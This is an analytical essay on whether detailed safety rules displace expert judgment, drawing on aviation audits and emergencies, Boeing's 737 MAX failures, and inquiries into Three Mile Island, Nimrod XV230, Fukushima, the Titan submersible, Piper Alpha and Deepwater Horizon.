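Airlines now measure such departures with line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride on ordinary flights. Crews volunteer, and nobody punishes them for what the observers record. Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reports results from more than 20,000 of these observations at over 70 airlines. On 49 percent of flights, the crew deliberately broke procedure at least once. Crews that never did so averaged 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, compared with 3.9 for crews that did so once and 7.5 for crews that did so more often. All three groups faced about the same number of outside difficulties, such as bad weather.

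Breaking procedure may lead to errors, but a tired or careless crew would probably break procedure more often and also make more errors. Observers also had to infer from pilots' behaviour whether a departure was deliberate. Deliberate noncompliance is not always the pilots' fault. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, found that deliberate noncompliance made up 17 percent of errors in one fleet and 53 percent in another at the same airline. They suspected that disregard for rules and badly designed procedures both contributed. Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, take a similar view of American military transport crews, who deliberately broke procedure on 40 percent of 700 flights.

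Most departures from written procedure do no harm. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, tried to record every departure on 60 flights, however small, and counted 899, or 15 per flight. The crews caught only 18 percent of them. But of the sample whose consequences Dismukes and Berman traced, 89 percent had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. When a pilot forgot to call out that the aircraft was a thousand feet from its target altitude, for example, the autopilot still levelled off correctly. The pilots also probably erred on well under 1 percent of their opportunities for error.

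Landings are a better test of whether pilots should depart from written procedures. Airlines set limits on speed, descent rate and alignment near the ground, and a crew outside them is normally supposed to abandon the landing and try again. In the audits that Werfelman describes, about 4 percent of flights had such an unstable approach. Crews abandoned only 3 percent of those approaches, while 87 percent ended in uneventful landings and 10 percent in landings that were long, short or well off the centreline. So about nine in ten of the crews who continued landed uneventfully, which is a poor record in an industry with one fatal accident in several million flights. Some airlines kept unstable approaches below 1 percent of flights. They typically checked the limits earlier in the descent, and asked pilots who had flown an unstable approach how it happened. Helmreich and colleagues report that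 changes to approach procedures elsewhere cut unstable approaches by 70 percent.

### Three emergencies

In January 2009 an Airbus A320 leaving New York's LaGuardia airport hit a flock of geese and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Its highest altitude was about 3,060 feet, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, took over the controls, and asked the first officer for the checklist for losing both engines, which was written for failures at cruising altitude. The first officer began the first of its three parts, but the plane was too low to reach the best speed for restarting the engines. A few minutes later the captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

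The National Transportation Safety Board supported both the crew's use of a checklist and the captain's judgment on US Airways Flight 1549, although people often tell the story as one of judgment beating procedure. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds on restart attempts that could not have worked because the engines were too badly damaged. But the board found that the crew used the most applicable checklist available, and that using it followed the airline's procedures (FAA, *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, 2025). It also credited the captain's decisions to start the power unit, which kept the aircraft's protection against stalling, and to choose the river over an airport. It attributed the outcome mostly to "fortuitous circumstances", including calm water, good visibility, nearby boats and rafts that this flight was not required to carry.

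The investigators recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. They also thought training for that emergency would give pilots practice in deciding which tasks to drop. They cited a NASA review of pilots' voluntary reports, in which crews handled over 86 percent of emergencies well when a good checklist existed and only about 7 percent when none did. Emergencies without a checklist are probably harder anyway, so the gap exaggerates how much checklists help. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts do best without instructions.

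In November 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart soon after it left Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments damaged the wiring, fuel and hydraulic systems, and the aircraft's computers displayed dozens of faults, many with their own procedure. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the crew spent about 50 minutes in a holding pattern working through the procedures. They did not follow every one. For example, they chose not to move fuel between tanks because they no longer trusted the damaged fuel system. They landed with no injuries.

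The Qantas pilots used the procedures to find out what still worked, and their own knowledge to decide which steps to skip. But there happened to be five of them in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three, and the aircraft could still fly for as long as they needed. With two pilots and ten minutes, that many checklists could have distracted the crew from flying the aircraft, much as critics of detailed rules fear.

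Swissair flight 111 looks like a case where following written procedures led to deaths. In September 1998, its pilots smelled something odd at 33,000 feet while flying from New York to Geneva. Within a few minutes they decided to divert to Halifax, then turned away from the airport to dump fuel and worked through a smoke checklist that could take 20 to 30 minutes. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 20 minutes after the first smell, killing all 229 people on board. Many people concluded that the pilots would have lived if they had ignored the checklist and landed.

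The Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated how quickly the pilots of Swissair Flight 111 could have landed, and concluded in 2003 that even an immediate diversion would have failed because the fire would have made a safe landing impossible before they reached the runway. The investigators still criticised the checklist for not telling crews to start preparing for a landing straight away. In a slower fire, that omission could have killed people who might otherwise have survived. But the pilots also misjudged the smoke at first, attributing it to a fault in the air conditioning. Manufacturers and airlines later rewrote their smoke checklists to put an early diversion near the top.

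### How the two coexist

American flight rules make the captain the final authority on operating the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may break any of those rules as far as the emergency requires, but may have to explain why in writing afterwards. This weakens but does not remove the incentive to follow a bad procedure for fear of blame. Degani and Wiener, who wrote that procedures exist "to aid pilots, not to enslave them", pointed out that a pilot who departs from them is a hero if he saves the aircraft and may face charges if he doesn't. They wanted airlines to decide in advance to accept departures from procedure in an emergency.

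A pilot's authority helps little unless the pilot knows when to use it. Airline pilots practise engine failures, fires and other emergencies in simulators, usually at least once a year, so they have usually had to make such decisions quickly before they face a real emergency. But the NASA checklist review found that limited time and money lead airlines to concentrate on common emergencies for which the checklists work. As a result, pilots get the least practice with the emergencies that most require judgment.

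Procedures also improve because pilots can admit to mistakes. NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. One pilot complained that his airline had changed its landing checklist without asking the crews, and that they completed it correctly only 30 to 40 percent of the time. Degani and Wiener recommended that airlines set up a formal, non-punitive channel for such complaints and require managers to answer them. Hale and Borys proposed a similar process for workplace rules generally. Helmreich and colleagues advise airlines not to punish errors, but they do not extend this advice to deliberate violations.

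Such feedback works well partly because small errors are common. Crews deviate from procedure 15 times on an average flight, so an airline can learn within weeks that they keep skipping a step and fix the step before anyone dies. An oil company can't learn this way from blowouts because they are too rare.

Finally, pilots die in their own crashes, so they have more reason than most workers to care whether a procedure works. That can't be enough by itself, since crews continued 97 percent of unstable approaches even though their own lives were at risk. Nobody can say how much each of these conditions contributes, because the large airlines adopted most of them together. But they plausibly explain why cockpit procedures leave room for judgment. Aircraft factories lack several of these conditions, so they offer a useful comparison.

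### Boeing

The engine on the Qantas flight failed because a Rolls-Royce factory had made an oil pipe with a wall that was too thin on one side. Australian investigators found that staff at the plant thought it acceptable not to report small departures from the design. Boeing's recent failures were larger, and investigators have examined them in more detail.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down repeatedly on a signal from a single faulty sensor. It played a central part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Under a long-standing practice known as delegation, Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. House committee investigators reported in 2020 that Boeing had been racing to compete with a new Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines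 a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed that training. In 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing kept the single sensor and relied on pilots to recognise the fault and react within seconds, but left the software out of their manuals.

Paperwork contributed to the MAX crashes. In 2019 an international team of regulators found that Boeing had presented the software to the FAA in fragments spread over many documents, so nobody assessed it as a whole. The documents could satisfy each requirement separately and still miss the hazard. But cost and schedule better explain why Boeing wanted the software to attract so little attention.

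Congress then ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, the expert panel reported a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the staff. Boeing had a safety-management system of the kind regulators recommend, but its procedures were complex and kept changing, which confused employees. Boeing had also reorganised the unit of employees who act for the FAA to make them more independent, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings, which gave these employees good reason not to use their formal authority.

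The month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as the plane climbed out of Portland. Nobody died. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug's four bolts so that others could repair some rivets, and that nobody had put the bolts back. Boeing's procedure required workers to record the removal in writing, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody did. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision. They also found that the procedure was unclear, that staff had been breaking it for years, and that the FAA had failed to see the pattern.

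Defenders of rules can argue that the missing form would probably have prevented the accident. Critics can reply that people skip procedures they can't understand, and that this one had become clutter. Both may be right, but if Boeing had abolished the record, the bolts would still have been missing and the inspectors would have had even less chance of noticing. A shorter, clearer instruction and workers trained to follow it would have helped much more.

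Evidence that managers overrode experts to meet deadlines is more direct. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague authorised to act for the FAA to sign off an aircraft so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the colleague had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. In that case the detailed standard supported the expert's judgment, and the pressure to override it came from the schedule.

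Boeing's engineers seem to have lost authority mainly because of schedule and cost pressure, while confusing paperwork made their objections easier to miss. This conclusion rests on inquiries that began after a failure and did not examine other manufacturers in the same depth. But Airbus works under similarly detailed certification rules and has had no equivalent of the MAX crashes, and Boeing itself built many successful aircraft under such rules. The amount of detail in the rules is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

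## Accident inquiries that blamed rule-following, and one that blamed its absence

Official inquiries are the source of much of what the public knows about Boeing's failures, and of many of the best-known examples cited by critics of detailed rules. Investigators can compare a firm's safety documents with the wreckage and find out who knew about a fault, but they already know the outcome and examine only failures.

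Investigators also can't count the accidents a rule prevented. Suppose 100 power plants would have ten serious accidents in a decade without a certain rule, and one with it. If every plant obeys the rule, that one accident will happen at a plant that obeyed it. Investigators will correctly report that compliance did not keep the plant safe, even though the rule prevented nine accidents out of ten, and they would report the same thing if the rule were useless.

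Inquiry reports also tend to include claims about what would have happened had the company acted differently. Some of these claims are well supported and others are guesses, so they are worth checking against the inquiry's own evidence.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began losing cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They had been trained to worry about too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

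President Carter appointed a commission of 12 people under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island (TMI) accident. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* gives the commission's main conclusion in its title, but the commission did not mean only the operators. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, it found that the operators' training had met the regulations of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and that those standards were "shallow". The company gave the training that the rules required, but the rules required too little, so this was not box-ticking in the usual sense.

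The commission also thought the sheer volume of the rules ["tends to focus industry attention narrowly on the meeting of regulations"](the Kemeny Commission's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*) rather than on a systematic concern for safety.

Some rules, combined with the way utilities recovered their costs, may also have discouraged companies from proposing improvements. Inspectors often made no independent checks, and their manual was so long that many did not understand it. Braithwaite and Braithwaite similarly found that nursing-home inspectors could not keep a thousand rules in mind.

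The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* is about as close as an official body has come to endorsing the box-ticking thesis. But its finding is a judgment about where people's attention went, and the commission had no lightly regulated nuclear industry to compare with the American one. The commission also did not recommend fewer rules. It asked for strict government standards and said that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence", because meeting the government's requirements does not guarantee safety.

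After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. It sends experienced staff from other plants to assess each plant and reports privately to the company's chief executive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed many new requirements and sped up a plan to station inspectors permanently at every plant. Companies also rewrote their emergency procedures. The old ones worked only if operators first identified which accident they were facing, while the new ones told them how to respond to symptoms such as a falling water level. Operators got more written instruction, but it suited the way people think in an emergency. In 2000 the NRC began concentrating its inspections on the plants and equipment that posed the most risk.

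No American reactor has had a comparable accident since. Peer review, new rules and better procedures arrived together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, and serious accidents were already rare. Some critics thought the response failed to address the real problem. Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, argues that reorganising the NRC did nothing to change its incentives. Nader, from the other side of the nuclear debate, attacked the commission in *Assesment of J. Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI* for avoiding clear answers, and noted that the industry was relieved.

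### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. According to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, investigators had to cut short their work at the crash site because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. They concluded from photographs and the recovered recorders that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct.

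The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine how the Ministry of Defence had kept the aircraft airworthy. His terms of reference, reproduced on a campaign site called *The validity of the Nimrod Review*, included the aircraft's 2005 safety case and who was responsible for any failures. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) describes how BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the safety case with a project team at the ministry. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

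The work went wrong from the start because the people doing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway". They set out to document its safety instead of looking for dangers. Of the hazards BAE Systems listed, it left about 40 percent open and about 30 percent unclassified, and it did not make this clear when it handed over the work. The ministry's team accepted the work, assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated the risk of fire from the hot duct as tolerable. QinetiQ endorsed the result although nobody there had read BAE's reports. With three organisations involved, each could assume that another had examined the hazards carefully.

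Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. That conclusion is reasonably well supported, because the duct was a permanent part of the aircraft, fuel could reach it, and the safety case was meant to find such combinations. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants' fees for the second version of the case came to more than £3 million, and that the exercise took resources away from managing airworthiness.

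Prescription alone can't explain this, because the ministry required a safety case but no rule told the engineers which hazards to list or how to control them. Lord Cullen, who recommended safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire, had intended them as an aid to thinking about risk. Critics could again reply that rules about documents are prescription too, but then so is nearly any regulation that makes firms show their reasoning, including the flexible kinds these critics tend to prefer.

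Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases. In a later talk, *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he listed these faults, which included excessive length, obscure language, audits that covered only process, and routine outsourcing with little input from the people who operated the equipment. He wanted to keep safety cases but call them "Risk Cases", presumably so that authors would begin by looking for risks. He told the *Piper 25* conference in 2013 that the ministry had also been going through reorganisation and funding cuts. Many of his 84 recommendations clarified who was responsible or simplified procedures, and the government accepted almost all of them.

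### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and destroyed its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical doctor. The commission interviewed 1,167 people over more than 900 hours, according to the International Business Times.

The English version of the commission's (NAIIC's) report opens with a message from Kurokawa calling the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He traces its fundamental causes to Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience", reluctance to question authority and devotion to "sticking with the program". This sounds like the displacement claim applied to a whole country, with people obeying instead of thinking.

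In its detailed findings, the commission attributed the accident to collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, the plant's owner. Scientific American reported that regulators knew plants needed structural reinforcement to meet new guidelines but left the operator to act on its own. In his own message, Kurokawa complained that the industry had resisted regulatory pressure and covered up small accidents, in a passage quoted by NEI Nuclear Notes (2012), an American industry blog. Yoichi Funabashi, a journalist who led a separate investigation, said that "the regulators pretended to regulate and the utilities pretended to be regulated", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Japan's mistakes* (2012).

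Obeying a boss is different from obeying safety rules. An engineer who keeps quiet because his managers want him to may be helping them break those rules. Fukushima is poor evidence that detailed rules displaced judgment, because the operator avoided the requirements that mattered most.

The cultural explanation drew objections at once. Common Dreams (2012) argued that close ties between regulators and the nuclear industry are normal around the world. Ikeda (2012), in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, pointed to questions at Kurokawa's press conference about differences between the English and Japanese versions. Blaming national character also partly excuses individuals, because it implies that anyone in their position would have done the same.

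The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima and was hit by a tsunami of similar height. Its owner, another Japanese company, had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. Its engineers shared the same national culture, so culture alone can't explain why Fukushima flooded. Kurokawa himself later co-wrote a paper that describes the accident as regulatory capture and a failure of governance.

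### The Titan submersible

In the fourth case, the company avoided outside rules and publicly explained why it thought them unnecessary. OceanGate, an American firm, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Most operators of deep-diving craft have them "classed", meaning that an independent society checks the design and construction against published standards. OceanGate's *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019) gave two main reasons for not doing so. The company argued that classing covers the vessel but not how people operate it, and that operators' errors cause most accidents. It also said that classing a new design can take years, and called educating outsiders about each innovation before testing it "anathema to rapid innovation".

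The first argument resembles the Kemeny Commission's warning that compliance does not guarantee safety. But the argument shows only that classing is not enough on its own. If most accidents come from operators' errors, one reason may be that classing prevents many mechanical failures.

On 18 June 2023 OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people on board, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the primary cause was OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering protocols. The company never properly established how many dives the hull could survive. The final hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it carried passengers to a wreck 3,800 metres down.

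OceanGate had said that sensors would detect a damaged hull in time for the submersible to return to the surface. The sensors recorded a clear change in the hull after a dive in July 2022, but the company kept using it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) adds that nobody had tested whether the acoustic alarm would reliably give enough warning, and that the alarm did not work as intended on the last dive.

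The company had experts who used their judgment, and Rush overruled them. He fired the director of operations in 2018, shortly after an internal safety inspection. In 2019 the director of engineering blocked that year's *Titanic* expedition by refusing to approve an earlier hull for the dives, and he also lost his job. The engineering post was vacant in 2023. An outside certifier could have refused approval without fear of dismissal, the protection that defenders of rules say experts need.

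OceanGate also produced plenty of its own paperwork. Four of the 155 pages in its safety manual dealt with the safety of dives. Under the company's scoring system, three "strikes" were supposed to cancel a dive, but the investigators found no dive cancelled this way, and former employees could not explain how Rush worked out the scores. No regulator had imposed these documents, and nobody outside the company checked whether anyone followed them.

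The Coast Guard's own rules also look flawed. Its local officers could exempt a submersible from most inspection by designating it a research vessel. After officers in Miami restricted OceanGate's use of an earlier craft, the company went back to San Francisco, where it had previously got approval. Local discretion let the firm look for a more accommodating official. OceanGate also relabelled its customers "mission specialists". The rules limited inspected passenger submersibles to 150 feet, based on how deep emergency divers can go, so no operator could lawfully take passengers to deep wrecks under the inspection scheme. Industry leaders told the investigators that this limit held back legitimate operators and might encourage others to break the law.

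That supports critics of badly designed rules, though OceanGate had other ways to get independent scrutiny. It dropped a plan to register Titan in the Bahamas, probably because the authorities there required classing. Patrick Lahey, who runs a rival manufacturer, told Congress that Titan could not have been classed and that every legitimate manufacturer certifies its craft (Lahey 2023, *Statement of Patrick Lahey*). The American Bureau of Shipping has classed around 100 submersibles since the 1960s, according to its *Pressure Hull Requirements for Passenger Submersibles*. The Coast Guard credits established deep-sea protocols with contributing to a strong safety record, though a fair comparison of classed and unclassed craft would need the number and depth of their dives.

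The investigators say that a director of safety at OceanGate could have significantly reduced the likelihood of incidents, but their own evidence suggests that Rush would have overruled or fired that person too. Their case for compulsory outside certification is stronger, because an independent body could have withheld approval whatever Rush thought. They could not compel foreign witnesses to hand over video that might have helped the inquiry.

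### Rules, their use and outside scrutiny

| Accident | Rules that applied | What investigators mainly blamed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Many detailed rules, which the training met | Weak standards, and treating compliance as safety | Strict rules, plus higher standards set by the industry |
| Nimrod | A compulsory safety case with flexible content | Careless use of the safety case | Simpler risk cases and clearer responsibility |
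| Fukushima | Guidelines that regulators did not enforce | Collusion between regulators and the operator | An independent regulator |
| Titan | Rules that the company evaded | Poor engineering and the lack of outside scrutiny | Compulsory independent certification |

Of the four inquiries, only the Kemeny Commission blamed the volume of rules, and it still wanted strict ones. None recommended leaving safety to the operator's judgment. Their agreement is only limited evidence, because governments set up inquiries after disasters, not after a rule has wasted people's time for years, and investigators who spend months on a disaster are likely to recommend more control.

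The people running two of these systems had also come to trust a long record without disaster. Nimrod's engineers relied on 30 years of flying, and the Kemeny Commission complained that American nuclear companies had let a belief in their plants' safety become a conviction. Rush had no such record, so he counted 49 dives by the scrapped first hull toward Titan's total. But most managers with long safe records probably feel the same confidence, and accident investigators never interview those whose plants stay safe.

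## Offshore drilling rules and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

A British inquiry into an oil platform fire moved further from detailed rules than any of these. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed one of its safety valves. Gas escaped and exploded, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the pipelines that fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

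Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that staff often departed from the platform's written permit system, which should have stopped anyone from starting the pump. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the offshore rules of the time as rigid, identical for every installation and enforced by inspection. Cullen wanted each operator to prepare a safety case that identified the hazards of its own platform and showed how it would control them, and to have the regulator accept it before work went ahead. He took the idea from the nuclear industry. According to Ships and Oil's *SEMS and the Safety Case*, it was the subject of the first 13 of his 106 recommendations. The government accepted all his recommendations, and the new regime began in May 1993.

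British companies had already made many changes by then. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that by late 1991 they had checked 400 emergency shutdown valves, moved 150 of them, and installed 57 systems for closing off pipelines on the seabed, where there had been only 10 before the fire. Some of this work followed from safety assessments like those Cullen wanted, but the equipment would protect a crew even if nobody ever read the safety case, so safety cases can't be credited with all of Britain's later improvement.

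### American rules in 2010

The United States kept a mainly prescriptive system, run by the Minerals Management Service (MMS). The agency regulated safety, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama appointed after the blowout, concluded that pressure for revenue and quick permits had often pushed MMS to put development ahead of safety.

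MMS was also understaffed. One engineer reviewed every drilling permit in the New Orleans district, several hundred a year. Britain had about one inspector for every 3 offshore installations and the United States one for every 56, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010), though these ratios don't account for platform size.

Under several administrations, MMS had tried to require companies to write and follow a safety-management plan that also covered their contractors. The industry opposed the requirement, and MMS adopted it only in September 2010. The American system was so prescriptive partly because oil companies had blocked this management-based rule.

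### Decisions before the blowout

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean rig hired by BP, was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. During drilling, the weight of a heavy fluid called mud keeps oil and gas in the rock. Before the rig leaves, the crew replaces much of the mud with lighter seawater, so cement at the bottom of the well has to hold back the pressure. At Macondo the cement failed. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) compares the decisions that led to the blowout with the rules then in force.

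MMS set both a goal and a measurement for the cement. It had to "properly control formation pressure and fluids", and it had to reach at least 500 feet above any layer containing oil or gas. BP failed to meet the goal, but MMS had no way of predicting that, because companies did not have to test the cement mixture or report the results. Some internal tests by Halliburton, the cement contractor, had shown that the mixture was unstable. The rules also did not mention centralizers, which keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP used fewer of them than Halliburton's model called for. A BP manager had objected that installing more would take ten hours.

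The 500-foot rule was precise, but MMS did not really check whether BP met it. BP's applications gave the height of the cement but not the height of the top layer of oil or gas. Three of them also said BP would pump 26 barrels of cement, far too little to comply. BP planned to pump 60, so the mistake did no harm, but MMS approved all three applications without correcting it.

The crew's best chance of discovering the bad cement was the negative-pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. No rule required this test or explained how to do it. BP's first plan for closing the well also left it out, but a BP supervisor on the rig used expert judgment and asked for it.

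The crew then misjudged the result. Pressure in the drill pipe kept returning, to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, which meant that the well was leaking. A Transocean supervisor attributed this to a "bladder effect", and BP's two supervisors accepted his explanation. Everyone the investigators asked later agreed that no such effect exists. Two senior BP engineers were on the rig that day, but the supervisors do not seem to have consulted them or anyone ashore, and no company policy clearly required them to. BP later made the call to shore compulsory. Several BP engineers said they would have insisted on more tests if consulted. This claim was self-serving, but the chief counsel's team believed it.

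MMS did have a rule that the company place a second cement plug no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed, but it waived the rule. BP asked to put the plug at 3,000 feet, which meant replacing more of the mud with seawater before setting it. BP justified the request in 40 words, and MMS approved it in less than 90 minutes. The official responsible admitted that he had no training in the equipment BP cited. If he had refused, the crew would probably have left more mud in the well, though BP could still have removed it before setting the plug.

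The last barrier was the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can cut the pipe and seal the well. MMS required companies to take it apart and inspect it every three to five years, but parts of the Deepwater Horizon's had last been certified in 2000. BP and Transocean knew this, and an MMS inspector who visited on 1 April 2010 did not mention it. The inspectors' checklist left out the requirement, so an inspector could complete it and miss the breach. But the chief counsel's team thought the 11 men would have died even if the device had worked, because gas had already passed it when the crew tried to close it.

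The crew's training resembled the operators' training at Three Mile Island. All the key people had completed MMS-approved well-control courses, but the courses mostly covered leaks during drilling, not the subtler signs of a leak while a crew is closing a well.

Box-ticking explains quite well how the blowout preventer was inspected, but not the problems with the cement or the negative-pressure test. Those arose because MMS had few relevant rules and BP's own procedures were late and vague. On 12 April one of BP's supervisors complained that "we are in the dark". BP sent the final instructions on the morning of the blowout, and they did not explain how to conduct the test.

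The better evidence that detailed rules displace judgment concerns the regulators. MMS staff noticed risks in parts of the well's design but suggested no changes, because they saw their job as checking specific requirements. One said that if he recommended for or against a design, he might be held responsible for any problems. His role of checking requirements and his fear of blame both discouraged him from using his expertise.

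Money probably mattered too. The rig cost BP $533,000 a day, and the well was at least 38 days late and had cost $142 million against an original budget of $96 million. The chief counsel's team listed nine decisions that it judged riskier than an available alternative. Seven of them saved time, and it was unclear whether the other two did. But the team drew up its list knowing the outcome, and BP staff denied feeling any pressure to hurry. BP also measured its managers' safety performance mostly by recorded injuries and safety meetings, neither of which measures the danger of a blowout.

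### What the National Commission concluded

The commission blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and thought those mistakes cast doubt on the whole industry's safety culture. One well is weak evidence about an industry, although Halliburton and Transocean also worked for many of BP's competitors. The commission also found that the regulator, MMS, lacked staff, expertise and independence. MMS's rules had fallen behind deepwater technology, and the commission complained that many critical decisions "were left to industry to decide without agency review" (reprinted in Landowner Law, 2011).

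The commission asked for prescriptive standards at least as strict as those of other oil-producing countries, which is almost the opposite of complaining about too many rules. It also wanted something like a safety case on top of those standards, beginning with the deepest and riskiest wells, and a safety regulator independent of the offices that earned revenue.

The commission's chief counsel was more sceptical of rules. He wrote that neither more inspectors on the rig nor another regulation after every accident would be enough, and called for individuals to take responsibility. The warning is fair, but his own evidence suggests that a short instruction to call the shore about any odd test result, which BP could have written without government help, could have saved the rig.

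### Whether safety cases prevent more accidents

William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, said the fatality rate in the Gulf was five times that in the North Sea, according to Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*. Britain and Norway both rely mainly on goal-based regulation, so the comparison seems to favour flexible rules.

Such rates depend heavily on which years people choose. Suppose an offshore industry normally loses two workers a year. Over 20 years it will lose 40, or 207 if one of those years includes a fire as bad as Piper Alpha, about five times as many. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* similarly notes that major disasters have pushed up the real North Sea figures. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson claimed, contrary to Reilly, that offshore oil under safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who reviewed her paper for American accident investigators,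 replied that published data did not support her.

Injury rates are even less useful. The commission found that the United States reported the most deaths among comparable countries but the fewest injuries, which suggests that companies there underreported injuries. Deaths are harder to hide, but many offshore deaths have nothing to do with blowouts, so a lower death rate may reflect better cranes or helicopters.

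Counting disasters doesn't help much either. If one regime has a major disaster every 25 years on average and another every 50 years, the first has about a 45 percent chance of going 20 years without one, and the second has a 67 percent chance. Two decades without a disaster would be weak evidence of which regime a country had. Britain also had many more inspectors per installation, which could explain a real difference in safety between the two countries regardless of the form of their rules.

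Individual failures can at least show that flexible regimes don't guarantee safety. In December 2009, four months before Macondo, a Transocean crew in the British North Sea tested a single barrier, judged it sound and began replacing mud with seawater. The barrier failed and gas came up, but the crew closed the well in time. Transocean sent a full warning only to its North Sea staff. Fitzsimmons's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* criticises the HSE because the incident took eight months to become public. Norway's Gullfaks C platform had a loss of well control in May 2010.

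The worst case was in Australia, where the Montara well blew out in the Timor Sea on 21 August 2009 and leaked until 3 November. The operator, a subsidiary of the Thai company PTTEP, had written its own plan for managing the well and had a general duty to follow good oilfield practice. After its cement job went wrong, it installed only one of the two caps planned to hold back pressure. According to Ferguson (2010), the minister responsible, the inquiry's main findings were that the methods the regulator had approved would have been sufficient, but the company didn't follow them, and the regulator's minimal approach gave the regulator little chance of finding out. The inquiry described that approach as "tick and flick", according to WSWS (2010), a socialist news site.

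The Montara regulator was therefore box-ticking under flexible rules. Critics of prescription could blame the regulator rather than the flexibility, as Ferguson's government did, although that government had an interest in defending its own regime. If bad enforcement excuses the flexible rules in Australia, it also excuses the prescriptive rules in the Gulf.

Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, opposed importing safety cases. *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) describes them as documents of several hundred pages that the public cannot see. Her organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform, called the system essentially self-regulation. She wanted the government to require the best available failsafe equipment and train workers to use it. The British pipeline valves support her argument, but the blowout preventer shows that equipment also needs maintenance and a crew that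 uses it in time. Woolfson, a British critic, argued that oil companies used the language of goal-setting to resist any specific target.

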